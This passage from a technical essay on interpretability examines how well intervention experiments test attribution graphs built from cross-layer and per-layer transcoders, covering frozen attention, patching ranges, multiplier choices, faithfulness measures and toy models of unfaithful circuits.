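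Ameisen and colleagues explain the decline by saying that a range covering all the acronym features "will not change their activation". Their own discussion of in-range effects suggests that the measured activations may change, because the features still receive an altered residual stream, but that this change can't alter the MLP outputs in the range. Both descriptions predict the same effect on the logit, but the difference matters to an experimenter who uses the activations themselves as evidence.

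The whole sweep is a better test than any one range, because the graph places the intermediate features at particular layers and so implies where the effect should begin to fall. If the effect stayed constant up to the last layer, the feature would have to be acting on the logit directly, and the graph would be wrong about the route. Readers can't see where the effect begins to fall when researchers report only the end layer with the largest effect, as Ameisen and colleagues did for the supernodes on this prompt.

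### Why direct edges are almost certain to pass

If a constrained patch covers every layer through which source $s$ writes to target $t$, and the experimenter has frozen the attention patterns and normalization, the fixed MLP outputs make everything between the two features linear, as in the local replacement model. The target's pre-activation then changes by $(M-1)\,A_{s \to t}$, the direct change that the graph implies. The experiment repeats the calculation that produced the edge, so it has to agree with the graph. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this, describing direct interactions between features as "nearly forced to be confirmed" when attention is frozen, and as guaranteed when the range ends at the layer where the target's encoder reads.

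A useless transcoder would also pass this test. If someone replaced the source's decoder vectors and the target's encoder direction with random vectors, recalculated the edge and ran the same intervention, the edge would pass just as well. Passing therefore can't show that the features play a role in the model's computation.

Suppose A activates B, B activates C, and C raises the logit of token X. The edge from A to B is 2, and B has a pre-activation of 3 and a threshold of 1.2. It follows from these numbers alone that negating A changes B's pre-activation by −4, to −1, which switches B off. Now suppose that B contributes 1.5 to C, that C has a pre-activation of 2 and a threshold of 1, and that A has no direct edge to C. If the underlying model works as the graph implies, C's pre-activation should fall to 0.5, switching C off and lowering the logit of X. The real MLPs have to produce the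 changes in C and X, and they may not. If C stays at 2, either the graph has the step from B to C wrong or something else in the model has made up for the loss of B.

The patched range must leave B's outputs free to change. A range that ends at B's layer fixes the MLP output there, which is the first layer B writes to. Ending the range one layer earlier leaves all of B's outputs free to change and still forces the edge from A to B, because the edge formula counts only what A writes below B's layer. The further a range extends beyond B, the more it overwrites the effect that the experiment is meant to detect.

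In the acronym case, when researchers suppress a word, the drop in its first-letter features is mostly forced in this way. Likewise, if the graph has no edge between two supernodes and the range extends to the second one, suppressing the first can't change the second. In the Michael Jordan experiment, suppressing either the "sport" or the Michael Jordan supernode had comparatively little effect on the other. That result therefore supports two parallel routes only to the extent that the range allowed one supernode to affect the other through the model's own MLPs.

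When the range ends earlier, confirmation is nearly guaranteed. Some of the source's later writes are missing, and the MLPs between the end of the range and the target add their own responses, which may strengthen or weaken the effect, but the direct part usually remains.

Normalization can also weaken the guarantee. The graph treats the normalization denominators as constants. In their tests, Ameisen and colleagues kept the attention patterns at their original values, but they describe no such step for the denominators. They suspect that the local replacement model gets the size of perturbation effects wrong because it lacks normalization denominators. That explanation makes sense only if the denominators in the underlying model were free to change.

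When the normalization divisors are free to change, an edit can affect features to which it has no edge. If an edit makes the residual stream 25% larger at some position, normalization divides by a number that is 25% larger, and every unedited contribution to a feature there shrinks by 20%. The pre-activation of a feature with no bias would fall from 1.4 to 1.12, and with a threshold of 1.2 the feature would switch off, even though the graph shows no edge to it from the edit. Hanna and colleagues describe freezing both the attention patterns and the normalization factors when circuit-tracer calculates edges, but they do not mention either when describing its interventions. Anyone comparing an intervention with a graph should check both settings in the version of the software they use and report them.

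### What frozen attention leaves out

The "Aunt Sally" prompt showed that a graph with frozen attention omits why the model attends to a word. Ameisen and colleagues also asked Haiku in what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and the model answered B. According to the graph, the answer came from a feature that is active on the tokens following "(B)" and from a direct path from the token "B". Because of the same omission, the graph doesn't explain how the model identified 1945 as the correct year.

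The researchers then found three features that seem to be active on the correct option in multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that they were crucial. The researchers hypothesized that these "correct answer" features make the end of the prompt attend to option B, from which the model then copies the letter.

If that is right, a test with frozen attention will miss the role of the "correct answer" features. The end of the prompt will attend to option B as much as before, however strongly the experimenter suppresses those features. The answer should barely change. This would agree with a graph that gives the features no role in the choice, but only because the graph and the experiment both leave out the features' effect on attention.

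A later method makes these mechanisms visible. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from the attention score, the number that a head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer) calculates for a pair of positions before converting its scores into a pattern. The score depends on the stream $x_q$ at the query position, which is doing the attending, and the stream $x_k$ at the key position, which it may attend to:

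$$\text{score} = x_q^{T}\, W_{QK}\, x_k$$

If each stream is a sum of features with activations $a_i$ and directions $v_i$, the score splits into one term for every pair of a query-side and a key-side feature:

$$\sum_{i,j} a_i\, a_j\; v_i^{T}\, W_{QK}\, v_j$$

Further terms cover the biases and the reconstruction errors. Researchers can then list the pairs by size and see which features made a head attend to a position. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to an edge, so they know which heads to examine.

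For the World War II question, the researchers found a fairly small group of heads responsible for the path from option B to the answer. These heads are inclined to attend to tokens with "correct answer" features in any context, and more so when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. To test this, the researchers changed the "correct answer" features on the key side, steering negatively on the tokens of option B and, in further runs, also injecting the features into option A or C. They took the results as validating the mechanism, but they could not fully explain how the model computes the "correct answer" features because error nodes hid the inputs from other positions.

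In another of their examples, the difference between two answers comes almost entirely from the attention pattern. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the color of a banana is yellow and "No" when the question says red. Both answers trace back to features on the word "banana", many of them generic noun features, and the differences between the two sets of features don't explain the different answers. But the information passes through different heads. One group attends to "banana" when the color fits, and another when it doesn't. On the yellow prompt, the researchers suppressed a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one, only in the query-side input to these heads. This moved attention from the first group to the second and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No", an effect that freezing the attention patterns would have prevented.

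Results are also hard to interpret when attention is left free, because heads can compensate for one another. On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, Kamath and colleagues removed "name of aunt/uncle" features from the key-side input of selected heads. Haiku then predicted generic aunts' names instead of repeating "Sally", but they had to edit roughly 3–10% of the heads. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many edits for the same effect. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", another in a later layer begins to. Freezing attention can therefore make a feature look more necessary than it is in the intact model. It can also hide features that work through attention.

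The new method explains attention scores, but the attention pattern depends on each position's score relative to the others, so a head may attend to one word mainly because something lowered the scores of the other words. Kamath and colleagues also built these graphs from sparse autoencoders on the residual stream, because the number of possible attention routes between two transcoder features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. With these autoencoders, effects passing through MLP layers are no longer linear, and the edges may hold only close to the original prompt. Tools for open models have started to include attention too. Neuronpedia (2026) added a version of circuit tracing from the research group OpenMOSS that combines query-key tracing with LORSA, a sparse replacement for attention layers.

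## What size of effect a graph predicts and how well measurements agree

An edge in an attribution graph is a number, so the graph predicts how far a target should move as well as whether it should move. When an experimenter multiplies the activation of source $s$ by $M$, and the direct edge is the only route to target $t$, the target's pre-activation should become

$$h_t(M) = h_t + (M-1)\,A_{s \to t}$$

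A constrained patch almost guarantees that the prediction for this first step is correct. Predictions about the target's downstream effects are more informative. They depend on the target's threshold, because a feature passes on its activation rather than its pre-activation.

### Where the predicted effect stops

Suppose a target has a pre-activation of 6, of which one source supplies 4, and a threshold of 1. Its pre-activation under a multiplier $M$ is then $2 + 4M$. Suppose also that the target raises the logit of token X by 0.5 for each unit of its activation, and that the source has a direct edge of 0.5 to the same logit. The graph predicts the following:

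| Multiplier | Target's pre-activation | Target's activation | Logit change through the target | Logit change through the direct edge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 10 | +2 | +0.5 | +2.5 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| −1 | −2 | 0 | −3 | −1 | −4 |
| −4 | −14 | 0 | −3 | −2.5 | −5.5 |
| −10 | −38 | 0 | −3 | −5.5 | −8.5 |

Zeroing the source weakens the target but leaves it on. The target reaches its threshold at $M = -0.25$, which follows from solving for the multiplier at which $h_t(M)$ equals the threshold $\theta_t$:

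$$M^{*} = 1 - \frac{h_t - \theta_t}{A_{s \to t}}$$

Below that point the pre-activation keeps falling, but the activation stays at zero. The target's contribution to the logit has already dropped from 3 to 0, so any further drop in the logit must come through another path.

A direct edge's effect on a logit keeps growing as the intervention gets stronger because, as Hanna and Ameisen note, the effect is linear and a logit has no threshold. In the table, all of the growth between $M = -4$ and $M = -10$ comes from the direct edge.

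Suppose the experimenter sets $M = -10$ and sees the logit fall by 20. The graph accounts for 8.5 of that. In a larger graph, some of the remaining 11.5 might pass through targets that have not yet reached their thresholds, or through features that the source suppresses, which keep rising as $M$ falls. But it might also come from something the graph leaves out, such as an inactive feature. A feature with a pre-activation of −1, a threshold of 1 and an edge of −2 from the source is off, so the graph omits it, but at $M = -1$ its pre-activation is 3 and it switches on. Ameisen and colleagues suggest looking for inactive features that are only "one ablation away" from being active. At $M = -10$, many more inactive features may switch on. The underlying model also recomputes whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct, while the local replacement model holds those error terms constant.

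For a supernode, the prediction bends gradually because each feature switches off at its own value of $M$. If a second target has a pre-activation of 3 and receives 4 from the source, with the same threshold of 1, it switches off at $M = 0.5$. A third, with a pre-activation of 7 and 2 from the source, switches off at $M = -2$. The total activation of the three therefore falls more and more slowly as $M$ decreases, apart from a small sudden drop where each feature switches off.

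A proposed circuit therefore implies fairly specific results. Each node on the route should change in the direction its edges imply, by an amount an experimenter can calculate. The effect through an intermediate feature should level off at a multiplier the experimenter can also calculate, and nodes with no path from the source should not change. If the proposed intermediate feature switches off at $M = -0.25$ but a logit starts to move only at $M = -10$, the logit's movement is poor evidence for that feature's role in the circuit.

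### Ablating every feature

To check many of these predictions at once, Ameisen and colleagues compared interventions with a summary of the graph called influence. They take the absolute value of every edge and divide each node's incoming edges by their sum, so that each becomes a share of the node's input. If $P$ is the matrix of these shares, the influence of every node on every other is

$$B = P + P^2 + P^3 + \cdots = (I - P)^{-1} - I$$

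This multiplies the shares along each path and adds the products. Suppose the target in the example above has three inputs: +4 from the source, and +3 and −1 from other features. The source's share is 4/8, or 0.5. If the target supplies 0.3 of the input to a later feature, the source's influence on that feature along this path is 0.15.

Influence has no sign, threshold or natural unit. It can also understate an effect when inputs cancel. In this example, the source has a share of 0.5, but removing it reduces the target's pre-activation by two-thirds. A comparison with influence can therefore show whether the graph ranks effects correctly, but not whether it predicts their sizes correctly.

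In one test of effects on the output, they ablated every feature on 20 prompts by constrained patching, tried several ranges of layers, and measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without the ablation. KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. They then correlated its logarithm with the logarithms of three predictors. Influence on the logit predicted the divergence best, followed by the direct edge to the logit and then the feature's activation. The indirect paths in the graph therefore help predict which features matter. But KL divergence has no sign, so a feature that the graph shows raising the logit for "basketball" would do equally well in this test if it actually lowered that logit by a similar amount.

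In a second test, they again ablated every feature on 20 prompts, but measured changes in the activations of later features instead of the output. They divided each change by the later feature's original activation, took the absolute value, and compared it with the ablated feature's influence on that later feature. The average Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of values, was 0.72. In the three examples they plotted, few pairs of features had a large influence and no effect, or a small influence and a large effect.

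The result is encouraging, but the patching range makes it harder to interpret. For a source that reads at layer $i$, they patched layers $i$ to $i+2$, a choice they call arbitrary. If the target is in layer $i+1$, $i+2$ or $i+3$, this range covers everything the source writes before the target reads. The patch therefore nearly forces the direct part of the effect and blocks any indirect path that the influence score counts. If the target is in layer $i+10$, the patch includes only three of the ten writes that make up the edge, although most of the MLPs in between can respond. The 0.72 correlation pools both cases, and a separate correlation for distant pairs would be more informative about knock-on effects.

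The correlation also applies only to ablation. It would be the same if every real effect were half as large as the graph implied, because the ranking would not change. The calculation excludes features that the ablation switched on, because it divides by the original activation, which is zero for those features.

### Comparing whole responses

In a stricter test, Ameisen and colleagues disturb the local replacement model and the underlying model in the same way and compare everything that changes. They disturb one token position and freeze the attention patterns in both models. At each later layer, they subtract each model's undisturbed activations from its disturbed ones. The two resulting vectors of changes should be the same.

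They compare the vectors using cosine similarity, which measures agreement in direction (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular), and normalized mean squared error, which also accounts for length. One layer after the disturbance, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 and the error about 0.4.

These numbers are easier to interpret together. If $c$ is the cosine, $r$ is the length of the predicted change divided by the length of the real one, and the error is relative to the squared length of the real change, then

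$$\text{error} = r^2 - 2rc + 1$$

With $c = 0.8$, an error of 0.4 means that $r$ is either 1 or 0.6. The predicted change was therefore about the right size or about 40% too small, though this is only a rough guide because the published figures are averages. If the predicted change were twice the correct length, still with $c = 0.8$, the error would be 1.8, which is worse than the error of 1 from predicting no change.

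Agreement declined with each further layer. Direction got worse gradually, while the paper describes the effect on magnitude as "catastrophically detrimental", perhaps partly because of the missing normalization denominators. Larger transcoders reconstruct the MLP outputs better but did slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on magnitude, so better reconstruction does not guarantee greater faithfulness.

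The cosines were broadly similar for CLTs and PLTs. PLTs had a lower error one layer after the edit, but in the largest PLTs the error then built up slightly faster. Ameisen and colleagues think the CLT may benefit from shorter paths, which give errors fewer steps over which to build up. On the Zagreb prompt, the average path from input to output has 2.3 steps in the CLT graph and 3.7 in the PLT graph.

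Interventions worked in many case studies despite this decay, an apparent conflict that the researchers acknowledge, but those case studies used a much less demanding test. The researchers usually edit a whole supernode, check the direction of the effect on a few other supernodes and the output, and choose the layer range with the largest effect. A logit can fall as expected while most of the model's internal response differs from the prediction. This coarse test may be enough to support a claim that "the Texas features raise the Austin logit", but the measurements give little reason for confidence in a claim about the size of an effect ten layers later.

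### The same kind of test in an image model

The closest later counterpart is *DifFRACT*, which trained PLTs on FLUX.1[schnell], a text-to-image transformer with separate text and image streams. Each of its graphs explains one target feature, not an output token. For each of 86 such graphs, the researchers selected the 30 features with the most influence on one another. They removed each feature in turn from the original model's MLP output at a single position and measured how much the pre-activations of the other 29 changed. This gave 870 ordered pairs per graph, before they discarded pairs in which neither the graph nor the model showed an effect.

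| | Image targets (51 graphs) | Text targets (35 graphs) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean Spearman correlation | 0.676 | 0.545 |
| Lowest and highest Spearman | 0.346 and 0.895 | 0.323 and 0.730 |
| Mean Pearson correlation | 0.769 | 0.744 |
| Target's input from features | 46% | 84% |
| Target's input from error nodes | 30% | 3.5% |

*DifFRACT* describes the image result as comparable to the 0.72 for CLTs. The tests differ in ways that make this a decent replication. With PLTs there was no patching range to choose, and the rest of the model ran normally after the edit, so the measurements included all knock-on effects. The researchers measured pre-activations, so they could also see changes in features that were already below their thresholds. However, the targets came from the paper's own case studies, not an independent sample.

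Pearson correlation, which accounts for effect size, was higher than Spearman because a few strong pairs dominate it. Among weaker pairs, the graph predicted effect size poorly. Two pairs with about the same predicted influence could have real effects that differed by a factor of ten or more.

In the last two rows of the table, features explain much more of the input for text targets than for image targets, yet the text graphs ranked the effects of ablation less well. The share of input that features explain is another common measure of a graph's quality, but a higher share does not necessarily mean better predictions.

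*DifFRACT* also tested a case in which the graph predicts no effect. One text feature, the suppressor, is active on the word "dog" and has negative edges to cat features. In the graph, other features represent the dog itself, so inverting the suppressor alone should not be enough to turn a dog into a cat. This prediction could easily have failed, but inverting the suppressor at a multiplier of −60 produced no cats in 36 images. Suppressing the dog features at −60 removed the dog from 29 of 36 images but produced only one cat. Combining the interventions at lower strengths, −20 for the dog features and −30 for the suppressor, produced a cat in 36.1% of images. The combined test changed both the set of features and their multipliers, so it doesn't isolate the suppressor's contribution.

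A further experiment compared the graph with a simpler way of choosing features. The image model tends to paint a stop sign red even when the prompt asks for a white one. The researchers suppressed a "red" feature together with three others, all at −80, across 240 images per method. The requested color appeared in 82.1% of images when the other three features came from the graph, and in 76.7% when they were chosen only because they were often active at the same time as the "red" feature. This difference was not statistically significant, so the color results alone hardly distinguish the graph from a list of co-occurring features. However, suppressing the graph's choices destroyed the object less often, in 13.8% of images against 21.7%.

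### Scores that involve no disturbance

Several other papers from 2026 assess transcoders without perturbing the model. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) measures how often the replacement model and the original agree on the most likely next token. For a model with 0.6 billion parameters, they agreed on 98.7% of tokens. The paper takes this as ruling out a poor transcoder as the reason certain circuits were missing. Matching outputs make that explanation less likely but can't rule it out.

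Two other scores measure how much of a graph runs through features rather than error nodes. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that comes from non-error nodes, weighted by the node's influence. The stricter replacement score is the share of influence from the prompt's tokens to the output that never passes through an error node.

Both scores depend partly on how many features are active. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of CLT on the open model Qwen3-8B-Base and scored the same 100 prompts with each. Their design, which keeps a fixed number of active features per token across all layers, had the highest replacement score, 0.617, with 360 active features. A JumpReLU CLT came second with 0.589, despite having the highest reconstruction error of the group (32.17% against 27.07%). They attribute its score to its 452 active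 features, which offer more paths for influence.

*Circuit-Diff* (2026) changed a single fact in a language model but kept the CLT from before the change. On prompts about the edited fact, the median replacement score fell by about 0.3, while completeness fell by only about 0.06. On prompts about neighboring facts, neither score changed much. The scores therefore respond when a transcoder no longer fits the model, at least when the mismatch shows up as reconstruction error, which the error nodes absorb. But if the transcoder reproduces every MLP output by the wrong mechanism, there is no error to absorb, so both scores are perfect.

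Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives a small example, which he describes as very preliminary, of a transcoder that computes its output differently from the model it imitates. The model takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each. A transcoder trained on ordinary inputs learns the right features, one for positive and one for negative values of each number. Olah then repeated one input, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere, throughout the training data. The transcoder learned a special feature for that input, because one active feature is sparser than three, although the model itself treats the input like any other.

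The transcoder's output is correct on the repeated input but becomes wrong when that input changes slightly. Suppose the special feature has the activation $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$ and writes that value to all three outputs. With all three inputs at 1, it writes 1 to each output, which is correct. If an experimenter lowers $x_1$ to 0.9, the real model lowers only the first output to 0.9, but the special feature lowers all three to 0.9. Olah found that penalizing differences between the transcoder's and the model's responses to small changes during training removed nearly all of the problem in this toy setting.

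### How a cross-layer transcoder can skip a step

Olah also points out a limit on how much a transcoder can differ from the model's own computation. Researchers replace the model one layer at a time, and each replacement has to produce the right output before the next begins. Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) loosen that limit, because a feature that reads at layer 1 can help produce the output of layer 5 without anything happening in the layers between.

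*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* argues that training rewards cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) for learning circuits that don't match the model's own. Its toy model computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The researchers set the weights by hand so that the first MLP layer computes the two XORs and a single neuron in the second layer combines them. They then trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. It reconstructed both layers perfectly, but none of its second-layer features ever activated. Instead, eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table and wrote the second layer's output directly. A per-layer transcoder (PLT) trained on the same model used second-layer features that read the XOR results, because its first-layer features could not write to the second layer's output.

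The incentive comes from the cost of activating features. Once a feature is active, an extra decoder vector costs little. In the usual penalty, the cost depends on the length of all of a feature's decoder vectors joined end to end:

$$\left\| [d^{1}; d^{2}; \dots; d^{N}] \right\| = \sqrt{\|d^{1}\|^2 + \cdots + \|d^{N}\|^2}$$

Four writes of length 1 count as 2 if they all come from one feature, but as 4 if they come one each from four features with the same activation. The real penalty then flattens out for large values, so the extra writes add even less to it. The training objective in the open library *CLT-Forge* (2026) uses the same joined length. Designs that only limit the number of active features don't penalize the extra writes.

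If this is right, CLTs in real language models should rely heavily on early features. In GPT-2 small, the researchers found more than three times as many active features in the CLT's first layer as in many later ones, while PLTs trained the same way had similar numbers across layers. In Gemma-2 (2B), nearly all the direct contributions to the output in CLT graphs came from the first two layers, but in PLT graphs they accumulated steadily with depth.

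Zhuo and colleagues found a less lopsided pattern in Qwen3-8B-Base. Their CLT used the most features in the middle of the model, 14.36 per token at layer 16 of 36, where the MLP outputs are hardest to reconstruct. But layer 3 had 13.8, far more than its reconstruction difficulty would suggest, and the last layer had only 0.90. They give the same explanation, that early features can write to later layers with little extra penalty. So training does seem to favor early features, though early layers don't always have the most active ones. Counts of active features can't show whether the model itself takes the steps that the CLT leaves out.

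The best example from a real model is the MIT software license, which Gemma-2 has memorized. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model continues with "sell". The PLT graph contains features for lists of present-tense verbs alongside features for "sell" and related words, which suggests general grammar with a memorized correction. Steering negatively on the verb features changed the prediction to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented license. The researchers found no counterpart in the CLT graph, which looks like pure memorization, a plain lookup from the words of the license to the answer.

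One critic of the argument wanted to see inputs on which the CLT gives the wrong output, such as values between the toy model's true and false, arguing that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions in new situations. The researchers agreed that this would be a useful test, but replied that two different methods of multiplication can agree on every input. Another critic noted that a single layer can compute the toy function, and that the license example might show only that the CLT missed one feature. The researchers replied that the model does use two steps, and that the training objective encourages the CLT to miss intermediate features. They also concede that in the license case the CLT could be right and the PLT could have invented the extra steps.

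The proposed fix is to penalize each decoder vector separately, so that four writes count as 4. A researcher who tried this on CLTs for Qwen 3 saw little change in how active features were spread across layers. This is only one informal report, but it suggests that the joined length is not the whole explanation.

### Why a correct output does not establish the route

An intervention puts the model in a new situation, so it is a natural way to answer the request for wrong predictions in such situations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes a related point about the Texas and California experiment. The real model, not the transcoder, answers "Sacramento" after the swap, and a transcoder that misrepresented the computation would tend to predict effects that don't appear.

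This holds for many kinds of error, but a skipped step can survive the usual test. Suppose the model computes B from A in one layer and C from B in the next, while a CLT feature reads A and writes both B and C. The graph then shows two separate effects of A where the model has a chain. These are the results to expect if the model works in each way:

| Intervention | Model computes C from B | Model computes C directly from A |
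|---|---|---|
| Remove the feature's writes to both layers | C disappears | C disappears |
| Remove only its write to B's layer | C disappears | C stays |
| Remove A but hold B at its original value | C stays | C disappears |

A constrained patch that covers both layers removes C in either case. To tell the two cases apart, an experimenter has to interfere with the intermediate step or end the patch's range before the layer that produces C. If the CLT has no feature for the intermediate step, the experimenter can use a PLT feature or a neuron instead.

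Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, rank claims about features, from claims that a feature is present to claims that explain the model's computation. They hold that claims closer to explaining the computation require intervening and measuring how behaviour changes. For a claim about a route, it also matters which step the experimenter changes.

Varying the multiplier can help here too, because a ReLU limits how low a chain's output can go, while a direct write keeps scaling with $M$. In the XOR model, suppose both XORs are true and a CLT feature writes 1 for each of them in the first layer and 1 for the answer in the second. At $M = -1$, the feature's write for the answer becomes −1. If the experimenter patches only the first layer, the real second-layer neuron receives two inputs of −1, subtracts its built-in 1, and outputs 0, because a ReLU can't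 output a negative number. At $M = -4$, the neuron still outputs 0, while the CLT's direct write would be −4.

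## Why circuit tests often use multipliers beyond ablation

Many published tests of transcoder circuits use stronger interventions than setting a feature to zero, which is the obvious way to test whether a model relies on it. Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of strengths "somewhat ad-hoc and empirically driven". Setting features to zero often failed to change the model's prediction meaningfully, so they used negative multiples instead. When they added features that were off on a prompt, they often needed activations well above those features' typical values.

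Ablating the features ($M = 0$) usually has little effect on the output, but some negative value of $M$ changes it. One possible explanation is that the features do play the roles shown in the graph, but the experiments capture those roles only partly. It is also possible that the features matter little and a large multiplier exaggerates their influence.

### A changed answer is a demanding measure

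Ablation may appear to fail partly because of what experimenters count as an effect. On the Michael Jordan prompt, 18L gave "basketball" a probability of 65.3% and "golf" 6.6%, a logit gap of about 2.3. Suppose that zeroing a feature lowers the basketball logit by 2 and leaves the other logits unchanged. "Basketball" then falls to about 20% and "golf" rises to about 15%, so the model still answers "basketball". An experimenter who looks only at the answer would record a failure, even though the odds of "basketball" have fallen by a factor of seven.

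The logits at $M = 0$ are the first thing to check. If the logit falls by about as much as the graph predicts, a larger multiplier only makes the effect easier to see. An unexpectedly small fall needs some other explanation.

### How much of the signal would have to be missing

Suppose the later layers read a "Texas" signal, and the edited features supply a fraction $f$ of it. Zeroing them removes only that fraction. The multiplier that cancels the whole signal is

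$$M = 1 - \frac{1}{f}$$

If the features carry a fraction $f$ of the signal, cancelling the whole signal takes a multiplier of $1 - 1/f$. This is −1 for features that carry half of the signal, −2 for a third, and −4 for a fifth. Features that were off and have to be added need $1/f$ times their reference activation, so features that carry a tenth of the signal need ten times. Both formulas assume that the missing part of the signal affects later features in the same way as the edited part.

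The two explanations are hard to tell apart because the same multiplier can fit either one. Suppose a "say Austin" feature receives an input of 5, of which the edited Texas features supply 1. Multiplying those features by −4 cancels the input completely, wherever the other 4 comes from. If the other 4 is also Texas signal, the multiplier has made up for an incomplete edit, but if it comes from the word "capital", the multiplier has used a minor input to cancel a major one. To tell which happened, the experimenter has to find the source of the other 4.

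It is easier to tell why a test needs a large multiplier when researchers already understand the mechanism by other means, as in Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, which applied circuit tracing to GPT-2. If the known mechanism suggests that a feature should have a large role, but the test still needs a large multiplier, an incomplete edit is the more likely reason.

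### Signal in the error terms

Editing features leaves the reconstruction error in place. If the model represents Texas partly in a direction that no feature covers, that part still reaches later layers when the experimenter zeroes every Texas feature.

Reconstruction errors can carry information that a model needs. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* examined a circuit of sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma-2 (2B). Removing the error terms destroyed the model's performance on the task, and restoring a group of features in the later middle layers repaired it, so those features evidently depended on information in the errors. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders reconstruct different activations, so the effect may differ in size for transcoders.

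In 18L's Michael Jordan graph, error nodes supplied about 14% of the input to one "discussing basketball" feature. If errors accounted for 14% of a signal, a multiplier of −0.16 would cancel all of it. A multiplier of −4 would be needed only if they accounted for 80%. A share that large is plausible in a graph dominated by error nodes, like the one for the malware request, but much less plausible in one that consists mostly of features.

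An experimenter could test this by also replacing the error terms at the relevant positions with those from a matched prompt, such as the one with Oakland in place of Dallas. If the errors carry the rest of the Texas signal, zeroing the Texas features should now be enough to move the logit. If the logit still barely moves, the error terms don't explain why zeroing the features has so little effect.

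### Similar features left out of the edit

Ameisen and colleagues often found many features with similar roles in one graph, and regard a single feature as contributing only partly to a component of the mechanism. They also examined twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. In the smallest CLT, with 300,000 features, one feature was active on six of the prompts. In the largest, with 30 million, almost half of the "during" features were active on only one prompt.

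When a transcoder splits a concept across several features, a researcher can easily miss some of them. Features borrowed from another prompt may also be the wrong ones, since the features that represent California on the Oakland prompt may not represent it elsewhere. A larger transcoder should leave less of the signal in the error terms but may spread the rest over more features, so it won't necessarily make zeroing more effective.

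If a large multiplier is needed because the supernode is missing features, adding related ones should bring the required multiplier closer to zero. But zeroing more features tends to do more damage whatever they represent. As a control in their study of planning in Qwen-3, Hanna and Ameisen found that zeroing randomly chosen active features occasionally harmed performance, while multiplying random features did not improve it. Tests that enlarge a supernode therefore need to compare it with random sets of the same size.

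The experimenter also has to avoid repeatedly adding features to make the test work. Hanna and Ameisen used a fixed rule that selected a planning feature if it was active at the last position of the prompt and either promoted the planned word or had that word in five of its ten most activating texts. Lindsey and colleagues grouped features by hand, but did so before measuring the interventions' effects.

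### Writes outside the patched layers

A constrained patch that ends early leaves out a CLT feature's later writes, which may be its largest. In 18L, as in many other models, the norm of the residual stream grows exponentially with depth. Normalization divides by that norm, so a signal that the model writes only once fades relative to later writes. To keep the signal readable, the model has to amplify it repeatedly. A single CLT feature can capture all of that amplification.

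Suppose a feature's writes at four successive layers contribute 1, 2, 4 and 8 to a target, for a total of 15. The multiplier needed to cancel the total then depends on where the patch ends:

| Layers in the patch | Share of the signal | Multiplier needed |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 1/15 | −14 |
| First two | 3/15 | −4 |
| First three | 7/15 | about −1.1 |
| All four | 15/15 | 0 |

If missing writes explain why tests need multipliers beyond ablation, the required multiplier should move toward zero as the range of layers grows, as long as the range still ends before the circuit's intermediate features. A feature that matters little would need a large multiplier at every range.

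Each PLT feature writes to only one layer, so a large multiplier in a PLT experiment can't be making up for missing writes from that feature. But a PLT may represent repeated amplification with a separate feature in each layer, as in the seven-step Copenhagen path. An experimenter who edits only some of those features still misses the writes from the others.

### Parallel paths

Lindsey and colleagues concluded that Haiku answers the Dallas question by reasoning in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, but that it also uses a shortcut. Removing the Texas features would leave the shortcut intact.

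Suppose "Austin" leads the next candidate by 3 logits, and the Texas route and the shortcut each contribute 2 logits to that lead. Zeroing either one leaves a lead of 1, so the answer doesn't change. Zeroing both puts "Austin" behind by 1. Multiplying the Texas features by −1 has the same effect, because the Texas route then subtracts 2 logits, canceling the shortcut's contribution.

In this case the edit is complete. The Texas features contribute to the answer but aren't necessary for it, and the negative multiplier makes them look necessary. The experimenter can check this by zeroing the Texas features and the shortcut separately, then together. If only the joint intervention changes the answer, each route can support the answer without the other. If zeroing the Texas features has no further effect once the shortcut is zeroed, they probably matter little.

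### Later components that compensate

Ameisen and colleagues also mention that initially inactive components could dampen the intervention's effect through "self-correction".

Suppose a Texas feature adds 2 to the "Austin" logit and suppresses a backup feature through an edge of −2. The backup has a pre-activation of −0.5 and a threshold of 1, and it adds 0.5 to the same logit for each unit of its activation. Zeroing the Texas feature raises the backup's pre-activation to 1.5, which switches it on and restores 0.75, so the logit falls by 1.25 instead of 2. Each further unit subtracted from the Texas feature's activation removes another 2 from the logit and restores 1 through the backup. A large multiplier therefore eventually outweighs the backup's contribution, but the logit falls at about half the expected rate.

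If later components compensate for zeroing, freezing them should make zeroing more effective. Kamath and colleagues' attention experiment on the "Aunt Sally" prompt fits this prediction, since they needed fewer than half as many edits after freezing the attention patterns of the other heads. By contrast, Hanna and Ameisen found that zeroing planning features did less harm when they froze the other features, because later features in that circuit passed the effect on more than they cancelled it.

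Ameisen and colleagues compared influence and ablation on 20 prompts, partly to find out how often the model compensates for an ablation. The results suggest that full compensation is uncommon, but the MLPs in the three patched layers could not have compensated.

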